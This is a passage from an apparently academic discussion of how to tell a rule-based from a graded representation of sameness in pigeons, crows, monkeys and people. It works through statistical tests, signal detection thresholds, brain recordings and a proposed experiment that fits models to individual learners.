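As q rises from 0 to 1 over 10,000 trials, accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, so the long training that Geiger and colleagues cite is weak evidence of a graded representation.

### First trials and training variety

Accuracy on the first trial with a new item can't reflect earlier learning about that item, but each learner has only one such trial per item. If ten animals each see one new pair and eight respond correctly, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Katz and Wright avoided this problem by using each new picture on only one trial, so every test trial was a first trial.

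Full transfer to new pictures, even on the first trials, fits both a rule and a graded representation, and a drop in accuracy may only reflect wariness of new things. An experimenter could reduce that wariness by showing the animals the test pictures one at a time beforehand, without any task or reward.

Average accuracy on new items may rise smoothly with the number of training items whether animals learn a rule or a graded representation, but individual scores could help distinguish the two. If larger training sets lead more animals to discover a rule, scores should form one cluster near chance and another near training accuracy, with more animals in the higher cluster as the sets grow. If larger sets make every animal slightly better at comparing new items, the whole group's scores should shift upwards.

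### Two groups that average 75%

Suppose two large groups of animals each average 75% on new items, with 40 trials per animal. In the first group, every animal has a true accuracy of 75%. In the second, half the animals have a true accuracy of 95% and half have 55%. The spread of scores has two sources, the differences between animals and the luck of 40 trials:

standard deviation = √(V + average of p(1 − p)/40)

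Here p is an animal's true accuracy and V is the variance of p across animals. The two groups come out as follows:

- In the first group V = 0, so the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25/40) = 0.068, or about 7 percentage points.
- In the second group every animal is 0.20 from the average, so V = 0.04. Luck adds 0.0037, and √0.0437 = 0.209, or about 21 points.

With many animals, the two groups would be easy to tell apart. With only a few, the test is much weaker, because two crows from the second group would have the same true accuracy half the time, and four would all have the same true accuracy one time in eight. Intermediate cases are also possible. If true accuracy varied evenly from 50% to 100%, as a graded account would allow, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 16 points. The standard deviation in a sample of four would typically differ from that figure by about 5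 points, so it could easily come out at 21.

Two clear clusters of accuracy scores would not distinguish a rule from a graded representation either. In the earlier model of relational matching, the weight a child gives to the relation changes continuously, yet a small increase in it takes the child from chance to perfect accuracy.

Differences between animals' scores also don't show whether any one animal mixes rule use with guessing. A pigeon that applies a perfect rule on half its trials and guesses on the rest will score about 75%, and a pigeon that makes a weak comparison on every trial may score the same. Only the second pigeon should do worse on subtle differences than on obvious ones (see the discussion of partial transfer).

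Runs of correct responses also help distinguish a rule from a graded representation if the pigeon uses the rule for long stretches and guesses for others. It then makes errors only while guessing, so it is right 50% of the time on the trial after an error. After a correct response, it is right 83% of the time, because it was probably using the rule. A pigeon with a steady 75% chance of success is right 75% of the time after either outcome. But a graded learner whose attention drifts can also produce runs, and 40 trials are too few to measure them. A pigeon at 75% makes only about ten errors in 40 trials, so its accuracy after an error is uncertain by about 15 points in either direction.

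Response times offer another check. Let f(t) be the distribution of response times when the pigeon uses the rule and g(t) the distribution when it guesses. If it uses the rule on a fraction q of trials, the overall distribution is:

q f(t) + (1 − q) g(t)

Wherever f and g are equal, the result does not depend on q, so if q rises during training while f and g stay the same, the curves from different stages should cross at the same points. A single comparison that gradually becomes faster would not be expected to produce common crossing points. This check needs hundreds of trials at each stage, and it fails if the pigeon also gets quicker at pecking.

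### How different must two items be?

The species comparison most relevant to the dispute varied how much two items differed. In *The comparative psychology of same-different judgments by humans (Homo sapiens) and monkeys*, Smith, Redford and colleagues (2008) found that people tended to separate identical pairs from pairs with any difference they could detect. Rhesus macaques shifted more gradually from "same" to "different" responses and accepted a wider range of pairs as "same". *Gauging response time distributions to examine the effect of facial expression inversion* describes the human pattern as a "zero-tolerance" strategy, while the macaques seemed content to make many false "same" responses.

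*The comparative psychophysics of complex shape perception* reports that people and monkeys order shapes by similarity in much the same way, so eyesight is unlikely to explain all of the difference between the two species. Smith and colleagues concluded that people use a categorical rule, while monkeys use a continuous measure of similarity.

A stricter threshold in people could also explain the difference, as it could for the students who sorted displays of icons. Davis and Goldwater, in *Using model-based neuroimaging to adjudicate structured and continuous representational accounts*, raise the same possibility. As *The Perception of Similarity, Difference and Opposition* explains, signal detection theory distinguishes a person's sensitivity to differences from the criterion for calling something different. Suppose two learners have equal sensitivity, but one answers "different" above 1.5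 standard deviations of the noise and the other only above 3.5:

| Disparity (in standard deviations of the noise) | "Different" responses, strict learner | "Different" responses, lenient learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 0% |
| 1 | 31% | 1% |
| 2 | 69% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 31% |
| 4 | 99% | 69% |
| 5 | 100% | 93% |

The strict and lenient learners' curves have the same shape, but this is visible only if the experiment includes disparities of 1 and 2. An experimenter who tested only 0, 3, 4 and 5 would conclude that the strict learner follows a rule and the lenient one judges by degree. Experiments therefore need to include some differences that learners can barely see.

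An experimenter can also try to move the threshold. *Gauging response time distributions* describes studies in which people changed how often they answered "same" or "different" when told to be more cautious about one of the answers. With animals, the experimenter could instead give larger rewards for one answer. Suppose a learner answers "different" on 84% of the different pairs at one disparity and on 16% of the same pairs. The experimenter then changes the rewards until it answers "different" on only about 2% of the same pairs. A learner that compares a graded measure with a threshold should now answer "different" on only about half of the different pairs.

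The prediction changes if the learner either detects a difference or has no information at all. Let h be the share of different pairs on which it detects the difference. On all other trials it guesses "different" 16% of the time, so 0.84 = h + (1 − h) × 0.16, which gives h = 0.81. Making it more reluctant to guess "different" does not affect those detections, so it should still be right on about 81% of different pairs.

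Even a clear result here might reveal more about perception than about the concept of sameness, since a learner with a rule must also ignore very small differences. The accounts differ more clearly once the learner has seen a difference, because on the symbolic account the size of that difference should no longer matter. Relational matching with a slightly different sample pair, as proposed earlier for crows, would therefore be a better test than the same-different task alone.

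### Errors on "same" and "different"

Under the threshold model, errors can fall mainly on identical pairs or mainly on different ones. In the table above, the strict learner calls 7% of identical pairs "different", while the lenient learner almost never makes that mistake but misses many differences. A raw imbalance in errors is therefore weak evidence about the form of the representation.

A choice between two options avoids this problem, because the learner does not need a threshold for calling a single pair "different". In *Asymmetry in similarity and difference judgments results from asymmetry in the complexity*, Ichien, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave 184 university students such a task with pairs of words and sets of shapes. Some students had to choose the option more similar to a standard, and the others had to choose the option more different from it. When the answer depended on features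 of individual items, both groups were right 84% of the time. When it depended on relations, the similarity group was right 81% of the time and the difference group 69%.

Ichien and colleagues think that people represent "different" as "not same", which requires an extra step. This would fit a symbolic account in which "not" combines with a symbol for sameness, and it is consistent with infants' trouble learning what "different" predicted. But each student had only six trials that depended on relations, and the results may have an explanation without negation, in which people pay less attention to relations when looking for differences. When features and relations favoured different options, students followed the relation on 61% of trials when judging similarity and 38% when judging difference. The researchers' computer model reproduced this pattern by giving relations less weight in judgements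 of difference, and such a weight can be continuous.

### Looking in the brain

Behaviour can fit both accounts because researchers see only the final choice. With model-based neuroimaging, they try to detect the steps before it. They calculate what each model would be doing on every trial, then look for brain areas whose activity rises and falls with the calculated values.

Davis and Goldwater describe an experiment of this kind in which people learned by trial and error to sort displays of striped patches. In one category all the stripes had the same orientation, and in the other they all differed. People then saw displays that mixed matching and differing orientations. Activity in the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain that is often active during analogies, varied with a measure of relational matching. Activity in other prefrontal areas varied with the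 entropy of the display.

The result suggests that people use relations even in a task they could solve by entropy. It does not show that the relations are discrete. The measure of relational matching came from a modified exemplar model, which belongs to the same similarity-based family as ALCOVE. Entropy was also closely correlated with the uncertainty of that model's decisions, so brain areas that seemed to track entropy may have been tracking uncertainty about a relational judgement. Davis and Goldwater add that the rostrolateral area is active in some tasks with no clear rule, and can become less active once a rule is familiar.

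Recordings from single neurons avoid some of these problems. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reanalyses recordings from four rhesus monkeys that had to report whether two stimuli, separated by a delay, had the same shape. The answer depends on both stimuli, so a neuron that distinguishes matches from non-matches must receive information about both. The monkeys earned a reward for correct responses to matches and non-matches alike, so expecting a reward cannot explain such a signal. The recordings were made both before the monkeys encountered the rule and after they had learned it, so researchers can check whether training created the signal.

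The evidence from crows is less direct. Ditz, Kupferman and Nieder (2018), in *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories*, recorded from two crows that matched displays by number of dots. Hardly any neurons in the hippocampus responded to number, whereas earlier recordings from the same birds had found many such neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, an association area of the bird forebrain. Neurons that respond to number represent the property the crow has to match, but they do not show how it represents the match itself.

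Finding neurons that distinguish matches from non-matches would not show whether the underlying process is a symbolic rule or a graded representation. Many neurons respond less to a repeated stimulus, and Davis and Goldwater note that this reduction can grow continuously as the second stimulus becomes more like the first. An experimenter would have to vary the disparity between the stimuli in small steps and examine single trials, because an average over trials could look smooth even if the neuron switched abruptly on each trial, at a slightly different disparity each time.

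The two accounts may also describe the same system at different levels, as in the network that *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* analyses. The descriptions then differ only for items that are nearly alike, because the network's activity changes smoothly there while a yes-or-no judgement switches abruptly.

### A test that compares models of individual learners

A better test would use several of these measures on the same learners and compare explicit models of their responses. Irregular polygons would make good items, since a computer can generate any number of new ones and control how much the two in a pair differ. Before the main task, each learner would practise choosing one polygon over slightly altered versions of it. This practice task requires no judgement about a relation, and it would show how small a difference the learner can detect.

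The learners would then do the two-item same-different task. Half would train with 8 polygons and half with 128, for the same number of trials. On one trial in ten, the pair would be new polygons that never appear again, and either answer would earn a reward. These pairs would range from identical to very different. The experimenter would record every choice and response time from the first day.

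In the rule models, the chance of answering "different" is:

P = q h(d) + (1 − q) g

Here d is the disparity, h(d) is the chance that the learner sees the difference, q is how often it uses the rule and g is how often it answers "different" when guessing. In the graded models, the chance is:

P = Φ(kd − c)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, k is the learner's sensitivity to differences and c is its threshold. Each type has two versions, because q or k can rise gradually or rise sharply after a long delay, so the shape of the learning curve alone cannot distinguish a rule from a graded representation.

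The models differ most while learning is under way. Suppose the practice task has shown that a learner can easily see disparities of 2 and 6. If it guesses "different" half the time (g = 0.5) and c = 2, the models could give these percentages of "different" responses:

| Stage of learning | Graded, disparity 2 | Graded, disparity 6 | Rule, either disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (k = 0.5 or q = 0.2) | 16% | 84% | 60% |
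| Middle (k = 1 or q = 0.5) | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Late (k = 2 or q = 0.95) | 98% | 100% | 98% |

By the late stage, the models are almost indistinguishable. In the middle stage, testing a single animal on 40 new pairs at each disparity would be enough to tell them apart, because under the rule model chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 20 points. A rule could still explain such a gap if large differences made the learner more likely to use it. In that case, the response-time distributions at different disparities should be mixtures of the same two distributions, with the common crossing points described above.

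The experimenter would fit all four models to each learner separately, using half of the sessions, and compare how well the models predict the other half. As in Löwe and colleagues' work, a control group would get random feedback, which would show how steep a jump can look when there is nothing to learn. At least twenty learners in each training group would let the experimenter see clusters.

The analysis also needs testing on learners whose workings are known. These could include simulated rule-followers and networks trained on the task in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*. With the networks, the experimenter can choose the number of training items, test with new ones and inspect the hidden units. If the fitting procedure often picked the wrong model for these learners, the experiment would need more trials per learner before anyone used it on pigeons or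 children.
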